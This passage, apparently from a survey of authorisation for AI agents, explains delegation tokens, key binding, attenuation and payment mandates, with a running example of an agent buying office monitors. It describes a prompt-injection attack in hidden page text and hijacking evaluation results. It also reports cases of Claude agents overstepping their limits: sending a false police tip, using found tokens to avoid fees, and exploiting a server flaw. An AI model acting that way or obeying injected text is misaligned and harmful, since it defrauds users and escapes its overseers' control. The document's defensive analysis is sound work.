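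If the manager later disputes an order, the shop's records may not show whether the manager or the agent sent it. South observes that services often log an agent's actions exactly as they log the user's own. Two banks that share a MAC key have the same problem, because either could have created the MAC on a given message.

### Agents that give their names

A shop could ask agents to identify themselves, but at present an honest agent may lose access by doing so. Saxton (2026), in *The limits of Claude's web access*, tested which websites Anthropic's model Claude could read. CNN's site refused a request that named Claude but returned a normal page to an ordinary request. These were informal tests over two days, but they suggest that developers may have an incentive to hide their agents' names. Any program can also copy the name in a request, so the name doesn't prove which agent sent it.

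Other sites in Saxton's tests challenged anything that didn't behave like a real browser, however it identified itself. This catches simple scripts, but an agent that operates a real browser is harder to spot, and South considers it nearly impossible to tell its actions from the user's.

Better detection of agents would still be useful. Booth and colleagues want access systems to distinguish agents from people, partly so that organisations can decide which actions need a person's approval. But a shop that knew it was dealing with software would still not know whether the manager had told that software to buy anything.

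### The confused deputy

A program can have real permission to do something and still do it for the wrong person. Norm Hardy described the classic case in 1988, involving a compiler (a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run) on a machine that many customers shared. The compiler had permission to write in a system folder, where it kept usage statistics. The billing records were in the same folder.

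Customers could name a file for the compiler's debugging output. One customer, who was not allowed to change the billing records, named the billing file, and the compiler overwrote it. The operating system had checked only whether the compiler could write to that file, not whether the customer could. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it had used the operator's authority to carry out a customer's request.

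An AI agent can make the same mistake while it is logged in as the manager. If a stranger's text on a web page gets the agent to change the delivery address, the shop checks the manager's session, finds it valid and sends the monitors to the stranger.

A fairly easy fix for the compiler is to check the customer's permissions, instead of its own, before writing to a file the customer has named. This works because the file name can be identified as the customer's. An AI agent usually can't reliably separate its sources this way, because the model receives the manager's instruction and the stranger's web page together as one body of text.

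### Why a valid credential doesn't stop prompt injection

A prompt injection exploits this mixture. Suppose the agent is comparing monitors and opens a page that contains, in tiny grey text, a notice to purchasing assistants that the item has moved to another shop and that they should pay there by bank transfer. A person would probably miss the notice or find it suspicious. The agent may treat it as part of the job and send $1,950 to a fraudster.

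Every check of the credential then succeeds, because the attack happened earlier, when the agent was deciding what to order. A longer password or a digital signature would not prevent this attack.

For this reason, it helps to treat injection and identity as separate problems. Booth and colleagues do so when they ask the public both how to prevent injections and how to limit the damage after one succeeds. A credential can help limit the damage. If the agent's token allows payments only to three named shops, the fraudster gets nothing, even when the agent follows the fraudster's instructions.

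### How often hijacking works

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested an agent based on the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic had released three months earlier. The tests used simulated email, travel, messaging and banking software. In each test, the agent came across data containing an attack while doing an ordinary task. An attack counted as successful if the agent carried out the attacker's task.

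The strongest existing attack worked 11 per cent of the time. Testers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote attacks specifically for this model, using some of the tasks in the simulated office. The best of these worked 81 per cent of the time on tasks the testers had kept aside. The new attacks also succeeded in the other simulated settings, which they were not designed for.

The model was the same in both tests, so the low figure mainly showed that it resisted known attacks, and a thief who wants money has good reason to write new ones.

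One of the attacks told the agent to send a two-factor authentication code to a stranger, which would defeat the extra check that many sites add to a password. CAISI also repeated five attacks 25 times each, and average success rose from 57 to 80 per cent. If every attempt had an independent 57 per cent chance of success, 25 failures in a row would almost never happen, so the remaining 20 per cent suggests that the agent consistently resisted some attacks while others eventually succeeded.

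These figures are too old to apply to current models, but a year later CAISI still described hijacking as a growing risk. It also reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were more vulnerable than leading American ones. Some attacks work on models from several companies, and a more capable model isn't necessarily harder to hijack.

A much lower rate could still be profitable. Suppose 10,000 shopping agents read a fraudster's page and it hijacks one in 200. Fifty agents then send $1,950 each, or $97,500 in total. A forger who guessed a test key wrongly left the bank with a false telegram to investigate, but when an injection fails, the agent carries on shopping and no bank receives anything suspicious. The company that runs the agent might notice the attempt, but only if it is looking for one.

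### Exceeding authority without an attacker

Agents also act without authorisation when there is no attacker. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which Claude did this on real websites, some run by US government agencies.

The best known began with an automated test on 18 July. A model called Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for sending tips to the police. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Claude as writing that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page. The page had no description of the killer. Claude left the name and contact details blank and submitted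 the form.

The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic discovered what had happened on 28 September, 72 days later, and in October told the police, who called the delay unacceptable.

The form accepted tips without a name, so the police had no credential to check. They could require one, but some real witnesses send tips only because they can stay anonymous.

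Claude's instructions told it never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but they did not forbid it to submit forms. A false murder tip is arguably destructive, since it can waste detectives' time and distress a family, but a simple program that enforced these rules would probably have let it through. Anthropic thinks Claude was only producing example content and wasn't trying to mislead anyone, but the police could not have known that from the tip.

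Two other cases involved access tokens that worked. Bot Mutiny reports that Claude Mythos 5, a more powerful model, found tokens in the settings file of a local government's property map and used them to send requests directly to the server behind the map. While helping an Anthropic researcher with a statistics project, the same model avoided a state agency's fee for database access by using a token it had found in the agency's public dashboard.

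In both cases the server accepted a valid token from a program that had no permission to use it. The agencies are partly responsible, because a token that anyone can get from a public website is weak protection, and human programmers sometimes use such tokens too. But the researcher wanted statistics, and nothing in the published account suggests that they had asked Claude to avoid the fee.

Anthropic describes most of these cases as "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around a restriction when it could have stopped. In the most elaborate case, a model that couldn't reach a scientific tool on a university's server found a flaw in the server's software and used it to run commands there. Claude also used link-shortening services to get around limits in its tool for fetching web pages. An instruction to finish a task can evidently lead an agent to bypass limits that a person would take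 as a reason to ask for help.

Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world effects and considers them much less serious than four incidents it had reported earlier, in which models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Claude's instructions in those tests described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to the real internet, so its requests reached real systems.

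After the October report, Anthropic kept its internal evaluations off the live internet while it checked its monitoring. It had also built a tool that blocked every case from the report in Anthropic's tests. That is encouraging, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet had also done well against known attacks. The cases come from Anthropic's own testing and internal work, so they are a poor guide to how often a customer's agent would behave similarly.

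### Stolen tokens

Someone who steals an agent's access token can use it without influencing the agent. Drift, a chatbot from the software company Salesloft, answers questions from visitors to companies' websites. Many customers had given it access tokens for their accounts at Salesforce, which stores sales records, so that it could look up and update contacts. In August 2025, thieves used stolen Drift tokens to copy data from the Salesforce accounts of hundreds of companies.

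Salesforce received valid tokens belonging to Drift, an app its customers had approved. The tokens gave access to all of those customers' accounts, so the thieves did not have to trick the chatbot or break into each company separately.

The most useful clue in such a theft is unusual behaviour, such as a chatbot copying a whole customer list when it normally looks up one contact at a time. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) reports that some recent misuse of AI models involved stolen or misappropriated credentials of business customers, and that this is hard to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour.

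Monitoring reduces privacy. Some businesses use Claude under terms that stop Anthropic from retaining their data, which also leaves it with less evidence when a key is stolen. Anthropic described this problem while announcing a system that keeps the records in cloud storage controlled by the customer. It had a product to promote, but the problem is real, because a stolen key looks the same as one used by its owner.

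### Comparing agents with the bank frauds

Like the wire transfer codes that Rifkin learned at Security Pacific, the Drift tokens worked for anyone who had them. The bank changed its codes every day, but an API key may work for years. The thieves who stole Drift's tokens also got into hundreds of companies, while Rifkin's codes gave access to one bank.

A hijacked agent resembles the computers at Bangladesh Bank, which thieves used to send genuine messages. The thieves spent a year inside the bank's network, but a prompt injection only requires text where the agent will read it. The injection can leave the agent's software and keys unchanged, so a security inspection of the manager's computer might find nothing wrong.

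Injection also resembles the false email about a supplier's bank details, but it deceives the agent, not the manager. Calling the manager back therefore makes more sense, since a manager whose agent has been hijacked may never have heard of the payee. A call helps less if the agent was free to choose the shop, because the manager then doesn't know which name to expect.

The false murder tip and the fee that Claude avoided are quite different from the bank frauds. Neither involved a stolen credential or deception, so there was no thief to arrest or fraudster's account to freeze. The closest precedent may be Frank Primrose's garbled telegram, which also caused a loss without a criminal. Sending the telegram back for comparison would have exposed the error, but repeating Claude's instructions back to Anthropic would have revealed nothing, since they had arrived intact. A rule against submitting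 forms would have stopped the tip if software outside the model had enforced it.

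## How can an agent prove whose authority it carries and pass part of it on?

A shop can enforce the office manager's $2,000 limit only if it receives the limit in a form the agent can't change. Most proposals put the limit in a signed token that names both the manager and the agent. They build on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, two standards that websites already use to let people log in and connect apps to their accounts.

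### OAuth and OpenID Connect

Under OAuth, a program uses an access token instead of the user's password. It gets the token from an authorisation server and presents it to a resource server, the system that holds the account or takes the orders. A shop can run both servers itself. If the manager wants the agent to order through an account at the monitor shop, the process has five steps:

1. The agent sends the manager's browser to the authorisation server with a list of the permissions it wants.
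2. The manager logs in there and approves the list.
3. The server sends the browser back to the agent with a one-time code.
4. The agent sends the code directly to the server, proves its own identity and receives an access token.
5. The agent attaches the token to its order, and the shop's ordering system checks it.

The code protects the token by keeping it out of the browser, where other software could copy it more easily. A thief who copies the code can't exchange it for a token without also authenticating as the agent.

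Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, explain how agents can use this process. Many access tokens are in a format called JSON Web Token, which has labelled fields and the issuer's digital signature. A token for the monitor order might contain the following:

| Field | Contents | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| iss | The shop's authorisation server | Who issued the token |
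| sub | The office manager | Whose account it is for |
| client_id | The shopping agent | Which program may use it |
| aud | The shop's ordering system | Which system should accept it |
| scope | Place orders | What the program may do |
| exp | 3 p.m. today | When it expires |

The ordering system checks the signature with the issuer's public key. It then confirms that the token is meant for this system, has not expired and covers the request. Other access tokens are random strings that the ordering system can't interpret, so it must check them with the authorisation server. This adds a step, but the server can reject a withdrawn token at once, and the string reveals nothing about the manager.

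OpenID Connect adds an ID token, which is a signed statement that a particular user has logged in. It comes from an OpenID provider, such as Google or the company's own login system. A program uses the ID token to learn who the user is, and a service uses the access token to decide what the program may do.

Agents already use OAuth through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The Agentic AI Foundation's *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* describes six refinements in the protocol's July 2026 version. But the token in the table has no spending limit and doesn't show what the manager wanted to buy.

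### Three tokens for one order

South and colleagues propose adding this information with three tokens. The first is the manager's ordinary ID token, which the OpenID provider signs. The second is an ID token for the agent, which identifies the agent and can describe its capabilities and limitations. The third is a delegation token, in which the manager authorises this agent to do this job.

The manager first logs in to the OpenID provider and registers the agent there. The company that supplies the agent could do the registration in the background. The manager then signs the delegation token. Here is a simplified one, in which the manager has added cables to the job without raising the limit:

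| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| Token number | 7741 |
| Principal | Digest of the manager's ID token |
| Agent | Digest of the agent's ID token |
| Permission | Buy monitors and cables |
| Shops | Three named shops |
| Limit | $2,000 in total, including shipping |
| Delivery | The company's office |
| Valid | Tuesday 9 a.m. to Wednesday 5 p.m. |
| Revocation | Where to check whether the manager has withdrawn it |
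| Signature | Made with the manager's private key |

The agent sends all three tokens with its order. The shop could check them like this:

1. Does the manager's ID token have a valid signature from a provider the shop trusts?
2. Is the agent's ID token genuine?
3. Do the digests in the delegation token match those two ID tokens?
4. Is the manager's signature on the delegation token valid?
5. Is the token in date, and is this shop on the list?
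6. Has the manager withdrawn it?
7. Does the order fit the limits, counting anything the shop has already sold under token 7741?

The shop checks the signatures first because it can't rely on a limit until it knows who wrote it. The order that came to $2,040 with shipping now fails at step 7. The monitors with only VGA inputs still pass. Writing limits that better capture what the manager wants is a separate problem.

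Step 4 is awkward because the manager needs a private key and a safe place to keep it, which JPMorgan gave up asking its browser customers to have. The shop also needs the matching public key, which an ordinary ID token doesn't contain. It would be easier for the OpenID provider to sign the delegation token after the manager approves it on a screen, as in OAuth. But the shop would then have to trust the provider about what the manager approved. Even if the manager signs the token, the shop still has to trust the provider to some extent, because a dishonest provider could vouch for a false key.

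The token also shows the shop how much the manager is willing to pay, so a shop that sets its prices customer by customer could offer the ten monitors for $1,999. South and colleagues suggest an alternative format, verifiable credentials, that lets the agent reveal only some of the fields. That helps with details the shop doesn't need, but the shop needs to see the spending limit to enforce it. It may be better to show the limit to the company's bank, which has no reason to want a higher price.

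South and colleagues' design is a 2025 research proposal, and they leave some details to future work. It is useful mainly as a list of what a receiver needs, because later proposals cover mostly the same needs with different formats.

### Tokens that name the user and the agent

An agent that uses the manager's password or browser session is impersonating the manager. South recommends replacing impersonation with "on behalf of" tokens, which identify the user and the agent separately. The OAuth token in the first table does this with its "sub" and "client_id" fields.

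With both names, the shop can block a faulty agent without locking out the manager. It can also record which of them placed each order and apply different rules to each. For example, it might let the manager change the delivery address but refuse the same request from the agent.

The objection is that a shop may learn more about people than it needs to. Flanagan (2026) points out in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that an agent can have authority to act without the service knowing who gave it. For example, a shop that has been paid in advance can sell cables without knowing the manager's name.

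Flanagan worries most about identifiers that would let different services link one person's activities. In Flanagan's example, a user tells an agent to find a flight that suits a medical condition, costs less than a certain amount and gets the user to a job interview without their current employer finding out. The airline needs only part of this instruction. If the agent's tokens carried all of it, with the same identifiers at every site, anyone who collected them could learn far more than which websites the user had visited.

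### Binding a token to a key

A thief who copied all three tokens for the monitor order could present them to the shop and pass all seven checks. Tokens that work for whoever holds them are called bearer tokens, and Flanagan's *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* (2026) compares them to cash. The stolen Drift tokens that opened hundreds of companies' Salesforce accounts were bearer tokens.

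Tying an access token to a key prevents a thief who has only the token from using it. In the OAuth version, called DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), the agent creates a private key and a public key, and the authorisation server puts a fingerprint of the public key in the token. Each time the agent uses the token, it also signs a short proof with the private key. The proof includes the time, a unique number and the address of the service the agent is calling. The service checks that the key matches the fingerprint and that the proof is valid and new.

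The proof does not cover the order. Someone able to read and change the traffic between the agent and the shop could change an order for ten monitors to a hundred, and the proof would still be valid. Normal web encryption should prevent this, but companies often decrypt and re-encrypt traffic at intermediate servers. Another method, HTTP Message Signatures, can also cover the contents. In September 2026, the OAuth working group discussed a proposal to use it for access tokens.

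Key binding helps only if the thief can't also steal the key. If Drift had stored its tokens and keys in the same place, the thieves might have taken both. Kasselman and colleagues recommend hardware that makes a private key hard to copy, but do not require it. They insist, however, that the AI model must never have access to credentials. Ordinary software around the model should attach them to requests, so that a prompt injection can't make the model reveal them.

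This is a good rule, but it doesn't stop a hijacked agent from placing the attacker's order with a valid token and proof.

DPoP has been available since 2023, but many services still accept bearer tokens. On 3 December 2026, Shekh-Yusef asked the OAuth working group whether to adopt a way for authorisation servers to announce that they require DPoP.

### The agent as a workload

Large companies already have to identify thousands of workloads, which are running programs that call one another without a person logging in. Kasselman and colleagues argue that an AI agent is a workload too, and that companies should identify it with existing standards instead of inventing new ones.

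In their scheme, each agent has exactly one identifier and a credential that ties that identifier to a key. Before issuing the credential, the company's system can check where the agent is running and whether anyone has altered its software. The credential expires soon after it is issued, and the system checks again before automatically renewing it. They call fixed API keys an "antipattern", a common practice to avoid.

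These checks might catch malware like that used against Bangladesh Bank, but not a prompt injection.

The draft also covers approvals by the user. Suppose the shopping agent displays a message asking whether to spend another $300, and the manager clicks "yes". Kasselman and colleagues don't count that click as authorisation, because the agent controls the window and could misreport the answer. The authorisation server has to ask the manager directly, for example through an app on the manager's phone, and then issue a token that covers the extra $300. They concede that the existing standard for this doesn't fit well when approval is needed mid-task.

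Giving every agent a stable identifier helps auditors reconstruct what happened. But Flanagan's objection applies here too, because if only one person uses an agent, its identifier identifies that person nearly as well as a name would. Kasselman and colleagues recommend disclosing as little as possible in tokens. If even the fields of a normal token would reveal too much, they recommend using random strings that the receiver has to look up.

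The scheme fits best inside one company, which can recognise its own identifiers. If the company and the shop use different authorisation servers, the agent exchanges its token at the company's server for a signed grant, then presents the grant to the shop's server, which issues its own token. This works only if the shop's server trusts the company's. NIST is among those working out who should arrange this trust, with posts such as Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026).

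Kasselman and colleagues submitted the draft in March 2026 to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF. A working group that adopts one agrees to develop it, but doesn't necessarily approve its contents. The last version under the original name, draft-klrc-aiagent-auth-03, was published in July. By September, a working group on workload identity had adopted the draft and replaced it with a successor, draft-ietf-wimse-aims. It is further along than most proposals for agents, but it is still not a standard.

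### OpenID Connect for Agents

*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (Nagabhushanaradhya, 2025) proposes putting more information about the agent into the ID token. The token would have to name the type of agent, the AI model, the company that provides it and the particular copy running. It could also include attestation, which is cryptographic evidence of what software the agent runs and where it came from.

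The model's name could help a shop that has had trouble with one version. But the shop would learn little from it about whether the manager approved the purchase, and a company might not want every supplier to know which model it uses.

The proposal also includes a record of each step by which authority reached the agent. The receiver must check that the steps are in date order, that it trusts the issuer of each, and that whoever receives authority in one step is the one who passes it on in the next. No step may add permissions, and the receiver must enforce any constraints. It then applies its own policy, such as a maximum number of steps.

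Signatures on the individual steps are optional, and the receiver checks them only if they are present. Without them, the shop has to trust the authorisation server about what each agent passed on. OIDC-A is one author's proposal, although the paper's title calls it a "standard extension".

### When the agent hires another agent

Suppose the shopping agent chooses the monitors itself and leaves the cables to a specialist agent. Agent2Agent, a protocol for handing work from one agent to another, supports this. In *Protocols Are Converging. Identity Is Not*, Trent (2026) asks whose token the shop will then receive, and warns that the user's identity tends to be lost after two such handoffs.

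The shopping agent could simply forward its own token, but then the cable agent could spend $2,000 on monitors. It could instead let the cable agent use a token of its own, but then the shop would have no evidence that the manager was involved. The better solution is attenuation, in which the shopping agent passes on a new token with the same limits or tighter ones:

| Limit | Shopping agent's token | Cable agent's token |
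|---|---|---|
| Goods | Monitors and cables | Cables |
| Amount | $2,000 | $500 |
| Shops | Three named shops | Two of the three |
| Expires | Wednesday 5 p.m. | Tuesday noon |

*Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains* (Asor, 2026) sets out exact rules for passing on part of an agent's authority. Rich Authorization Requests, a 2023 extension to OAuth, already lets a token list permitted actions in detail. Asor adds a common way of writing limits, such as a maximum, a list of permitted values or a list of forbidden ones, so that a computer can compare two tokens. The second token can't set a higher maximum than the first or permit any value missing from the first token's list.

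Each limit in the first token must also appear in the second. A cable agent's token with a $500 maximum but no list of goods would be invalid, because omitting the list would remove that limit. If the shop doesn't understand a type of limit, it must refuse the order.

These rules prevent a hijacked shopping agent from passing on more authority than it has. A prompt injection could not make it authorize a stranger's agent to spend $5,000 or to buy chairs. It could still make it authorize that agent to spend the full $2,000, since the rules let an agent pass on the same limits it has.

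### Checking a chain without calling the issuer

Under Asor's scheme, the cable agent sends the shop both tokens. The second contains a digest of the first, which ties them together. The shop needs to know in advance only the public key that the first token should match. It makes eight checks:

1. Both signatures are valid, and the first matches a key the shop trusts.
2. The digest in the second token matches the first token.
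3. The chain isn't longer than the first token allows.
4. The second token's limits are the same as the first's or tighter.
5. Both tokens are in date, and the second expires no later than the first.
6. The cable agent proves that it has the key to which the second token is tied.
7. Neither token is on the shop's saved list of withdrawn tokens.
8. The order fits the second token's limits.

An order for $380 of cables passes. If the cable agent changes its limit from $500 to $1,500, the signature on the second token no longer matches and step 1 fails. If the shopping agent writes $5,000 into the second token, the signature is valid, but step 4 fails because the manager allowed only $2,000. If somebody swaps the first token for an old one with a limit of $20,000, step 2 fails.

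None of this requires a call to the manager's authorisation server, so the cable shop can accept orders when that server is down, and the server gets no record of where the agent shops. But the shop sees the whole chain, including the $2,000 the manager had available, although it needs to know only about the $500.

Step 1 appears to have a gap. Asor specifies whose key must sign the first token but not whose key must sign the second. The obvious rule is that the shopping agent must sign the second token with the key that its own token is tied to. Without such a rule, a thief who copied the first token could write a second one, tie it to their own key and pass every check. An implementation could easily add the rule, but two shops that chose different rules might disagree about which chains are valid.

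Attenuation is older than AI agents. Macaroons, introduced in 2014, let whoever holds a credential add restrictions before passing it on. As with a MAC, checking a macaroon requires the secret key used to create it, so anyone who can check one can also create one. That is acceptable when a company checks its own credentials, but the manager wouldn't want every shop to be able to create new spending permissions. Asor uses digital signatures for this reason.

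Asor's proposal is an individual draft from August 2026, published with software and test cases. The test cases include chains that a receiver should reject, such as one with a widened permission or a substituted first token. The tests should help developers find mistakes, but nobody has shown that ordinary shops would do this much checking to sell a $15 cable.

### A signed record of who passed on what

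OAuth Token Exchange, a standard from 2020, is a simpler way to show that the cable agent is acting for the shopping agent. An agent gives the authorisation server one token and gets back another, which can list the agents in a field called "act", short for actor. For the cables, the new token would name the manager as the user, the cable agent as the current actor and the shopping agent as the previous one. FusionAuth, which sells login software, now supports token exchange for agents that act on behalf of users.

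The list is meant for audits. Under the standard, the shop should base its decision on the user, the current actor and the token's main permissions, not on earlier actors. *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) identifies two other weaknesses. The list doesn't show what limits each agent passed on, and the authorisation server writes it without signed confirmation from the delegating agent.

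Signed confirmation helps settle disputes over how much authority an agent passed on. Suppose the cable agent spends $900 on cables with a valid token for that amount, but the company that runs the shopping agent insists that its agent passed on authority to spend only $500. With an ordinary "act" list, the only evidence is the authorisation server's record, much as banks relied on SWIFT's logs when they shared MAC keys. If the shopping agent signed a handover for $500, an arbitrator can see that the amount was changed later. If it signed one for $900, its operator has to explain why. Attenuation wouldn't settle this, because both amounts are below $2,000.

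Several groups are designing signed records of this kind. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) describes six versions, some of which disclose only part of the chain. A company might use one of these to keep a cable shop from learning which other firms it uses. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) focuses on who is presenting the current token and leaves signed evidence about earlier agents to an optional experimental companion, *OAuth Actor Receipts for Delegation Provenance*.

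All of these were individual drafts when published between April and June 2026. Having so many formats is a problem for a small shop, which can't support a different one for every customer's agent. Flanagan suspects that deciding when to use these mechanisms, and what information to put in them, will be at least as hard as developing them.

### How several agents can overspend together

Attenuation limits the spending each token allows, but not the total across tokens. Suppose the shopping agent hires five cable agents and gives each a valid token for $500. Every token is within the manager's $2,000 limit, but together they allow $2,500. The shopping agent also keeps its original token, which allows another $2,000.

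One cable agent can also overspend by splitting its purchases between shops, because Asor's eight checks don't record earlier orders. The agent could even place two $500 orders at the same shop, unless the shop keeps a total for each token.

Asor acknowledges that the tokens do not restrict how many agents a parent can hire, and leaves this to whoever issues them. There are a few ways to deal with it:

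- **Divide the budget in advance.** The shopping agent gives one cable agent $500 and treats its own limit as $1,500. This is simple, but the original token still allows $2,000, so software that the AI model can't override has to do the subtraction.
- **Tie each token to one shop.** That shop can then keep the total for the token. The shopping agent loses some freedom to compare prices, and somebody still has to make sure that the tokens add up to no more than $2,000.
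- **Keep one running total.** Every shop asks a central service before accepting an order.

The third is the most reliable. Before the cable agent buys anything, the central service reserves $500 and reduces the available balance from $2,000 to $1,500. The cables cost $380, so the service releases the other $120, which leaves $1,620 for monitors. The service has to process requests one at a time. If $600 is left and two agents each ask for $500 at the same moment, it must deduct the first $500 before it considers the second request.

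But this means the shop can no longer check a purchase by itself, which is the main advantage of using a chain. If the service is down, the agents can't buy anything, and its operator sees every purchase. A sensible compromise is for shops to check the goods and the chain of tokens, while the company's bank or card issuer keeps the total. The bank or issuer already handles every payment from the account, although an agent with access to a second account could still exceed the overall limit.

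### Withdrawing authority while agents are working

A manager who finds out that an agent has been hijacked needs to stop it quickly. If shops look up every token with the authorisation server, the server can mark the agent's token as withdrawn and the next lookup will fail. If shops check tokens themselves, the withdrawal takes effect at each shop only when that shop is told about it.

Asor has shops keep a saved list of withdrawn tokens. Suppose a shop updates its list at 9:55 and 10:55, and the manager withdraws the cable agent's token at 10:00. The shop could keep accepting the agent's orders until 10:55, or only until 10:05 if the token expires then. Asor therefore recommends that tokens for individual actions last only seconds or minutes.

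Short-lived tokens make long jobs harder to run. The job in the example runs for 32 hours, from 9 a.m. on Tuesday to 5 p.m. on Wednesday. An agent with five-minute tokens would need about 384 of them, and would have to stop if the server that issues them were down for more than a few minutes. Agents can get new tokens automatically with a longer-lived credential called a refresh token, but then a thief will try to steal that instead. For this reason, Nagabhushanaradhya advises particular care with agents' refresh tokens.

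Kasselman and colleagues also suggest that services warn each other. A service that learns of a stolen token or a cancelled session can notify the others, which should then end the agent's access or check its permission again. This could be faster than waiting for the next list, but it works only between services that have agreed to exchange warnings.

None of these methods cancels an order that a shop has already accepted. Suppose the manager withdraws the first token after the shopping agent has bought the monitors, but while the cable agent is still comparing prices. The monitors will still arrive on Friday, but shops should reject new orders from both agents, because the cable agent's authority also depends on that token.

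If the agent was hijacked, stopping everything is clearly right, and the manager can order the cables separately. If the manager only wanted to prevent further spending on monitors, it would have been better to let the cable agent finish. Expiry can also accidentally stop work that should have finished, for example when an agent's permission ends at 5:00 p.m., after it reserves the monitors at 4:58 but before it pays at 5:01.

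Systems for agents should therefore let the manager choose between blocking new work and stopping all work immediately. They should also keep a list of open orders, since the manager will have to cancel them with each shop.

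## How can a payment show what the user asked the agent to buy?

A delegation token can show a shop that the office manager let an agent spend $2,000 on monitors. It doesn't record which monitors the agent chose, what the shop promised to deliver, or whether the manager saw the order. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, uses mandates to connect the manager's permission to one basket and one payment.

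*Whispers of Wealth* (Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta, 2026) describes the three mandates of version 0.1. An intent mandate recorded what the user wanted, a cart mandate listed the items and price, and a payment mandate authorised the transfer. Version 0.2, released in April 2026, has only two kinds. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the shop. A payment mandate covers how the agent may pay and goes to the companies that handle the money. Either can be open, setting limits for a purchase the agent has yet to choose, or closed, authorising one specific purchase.

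Besides the agent and the shop, AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives work to three other parties:

- **The approval screen** (AP2's term is "trusted surface") shows the manager what a mandate contains and obtains consent. It must not rely on an AI model.
- **The wallet** ("credential provider") holds the company's card and releases a payment token for it.
- **The payment processor** collects the money for the shop.

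One company can do several of these jobs. Ordinary software has to carry out the checks, even if an AI model handles the conversation.

### With the manager present

Suppose the manager stays at the desk while the agent shops. The purchase then has six steps:

1. The agent fills a basket with ten monitors at $190 each and $60 for shipping. The shop signs a record of the basket and the total, $1,960.
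2. The agent picks the company card from the options in the wallet and drafts a checkout mandate and a payment mandate.
3. The approval screen shows both drafts to the manager, who confirms with a fingerprint. The screen signs them with the manager's key.
4. The agent sends the payment mandate to the wallet, which checks the signature and returns a token for this payment.
5. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandate to the shop. The shop checks that the manager approved the same basket it signed in step 1, then asks its processor to collect the money.
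6. The processor checks that the token belongs to this basket. The shop signs a receipt for the order and the processor signs one for the payment.

Both mandates contain a digest of the shop's signed record. If somebody attaches the payment mandate to a different basket, the digests no longer match and the payment fails. The digest also lets the wallet confirm that the payment is for a particular basket without seeing what is in it.

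If identical baskets always produced identical digests, a wallet company could work out what was in a user's basket by filling test baskets at the shop until one digest matched. AP2 therefore requires the shop to use a signature that includes randomness, or to add a random string.

The manager gains little from this compared with paying on the shop's own website. AP2's documentation acknowledges that an ordinary checkout could often replace this version, since the user sees the final basket either way. Mandates are more useful when the user isn't there to check the basket before the agent pays.

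### With the manager away

Now suppose the manager wants to go home and let the agent buy the monitors when it finds a good price. The agent proposes limits, and the manager approves them on the same screen. This produces two open mandates:

| | Open checkout mandate | Open payment mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Who will check it | The shop | The wallet and the processor |
| Where | Three named shops | The same three shops |
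| What | Ten monitors, model A or model B | At most $2,000, on the company card |
| Which agent | The agent's public key | The agent's public key |
| Until | Wednesday 5 p.m. | Wednesday 5 p.m. |

The payment mandate also has a digest of the checkout mandate, so that the agent can't use the money for some other task.

That night the agent finds model A for $190. The shop signs the basket as before, but this time the agent writes the closed mandates and signs them with its own key. It sends the open and closed payment mandates to the wallet, and the open and closed checkout mandates to the shop. The shop checks that its name is on the list, that the basket has ten approved monitors, and that the agent signed the closed mandate with the key the manager named. The wallet checks the amount, the payee and the card.

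A thief who copies the open mandates can't use them without the agent's key. The shop rejects the order if a prompt injection makes the agent try to buy chairs, and the wallet rejects a total of $2,040 because it exceeds the $2,000 limit. The shop doesn't need to see this limit, which removes the temptation to charge $1,999. This protection is weaker if the shop is its own payment processor, because the processor sees the limit.

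The built-in limits are quite rigid. The manager can't simply approve "monitors", because the checkout mandate lists acceptable products by their identifiers. The agent therefore has to do much of its research before the manager leaves. The agent also can't split the order between two shops under the items limit. Developers can define new kinds of limit, but a receiver must reject any it doesn't understand. A shop that rejects a limit for this reason can ask the agent to bring the manager back to approve the final basket.

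Some of the rules are also unclear. If the agent orders six of model A and four of model B, AP2's method for matching items would accept the order, but its description of the list allows "one and only one" of the acceptable items. Two shops could reasonably disagree about whether the order is valid. More worryingly, AP2 defines the amount limit in cents, so $2,000 is 200000, but one of its examples uses 100.50, apparently in dollars. A wallet that read 200000 as dollars would let the agent spend $200,000.

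### Using a mandate twice

An agent with one open mandate could close it at two shops at once and buy twenty monitors for $3,920. Under AP2, the agent's software is not supposed to submit a second purchase until it has a signed receipt showing that the first one failed. Wallets, card networks and processors may reject overlapping purchases, but they don't have to.

AP2 relies on ordinary software around the AI model to enforce the rule. The wallet seems a better place to enforce it, because AP2 treats the agent as a possible attacker and the wallet sees every payment from the card. A prompt injection shouldn't be able to override the software, but a dishonest or careless agent company could leave it out.

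For repeated purchases, the manager can set a frequency and a total budget. An agent might be allowed to buy cables once a month for a year, with a budget of $600, so somebody again has to keep a running total. AP2 doesn't yet cover handing part of a mandate to another agent, so the shopping agent couldn't use it to authorize a specialist cable agent to spend $500.

### Showing each party only what it needs

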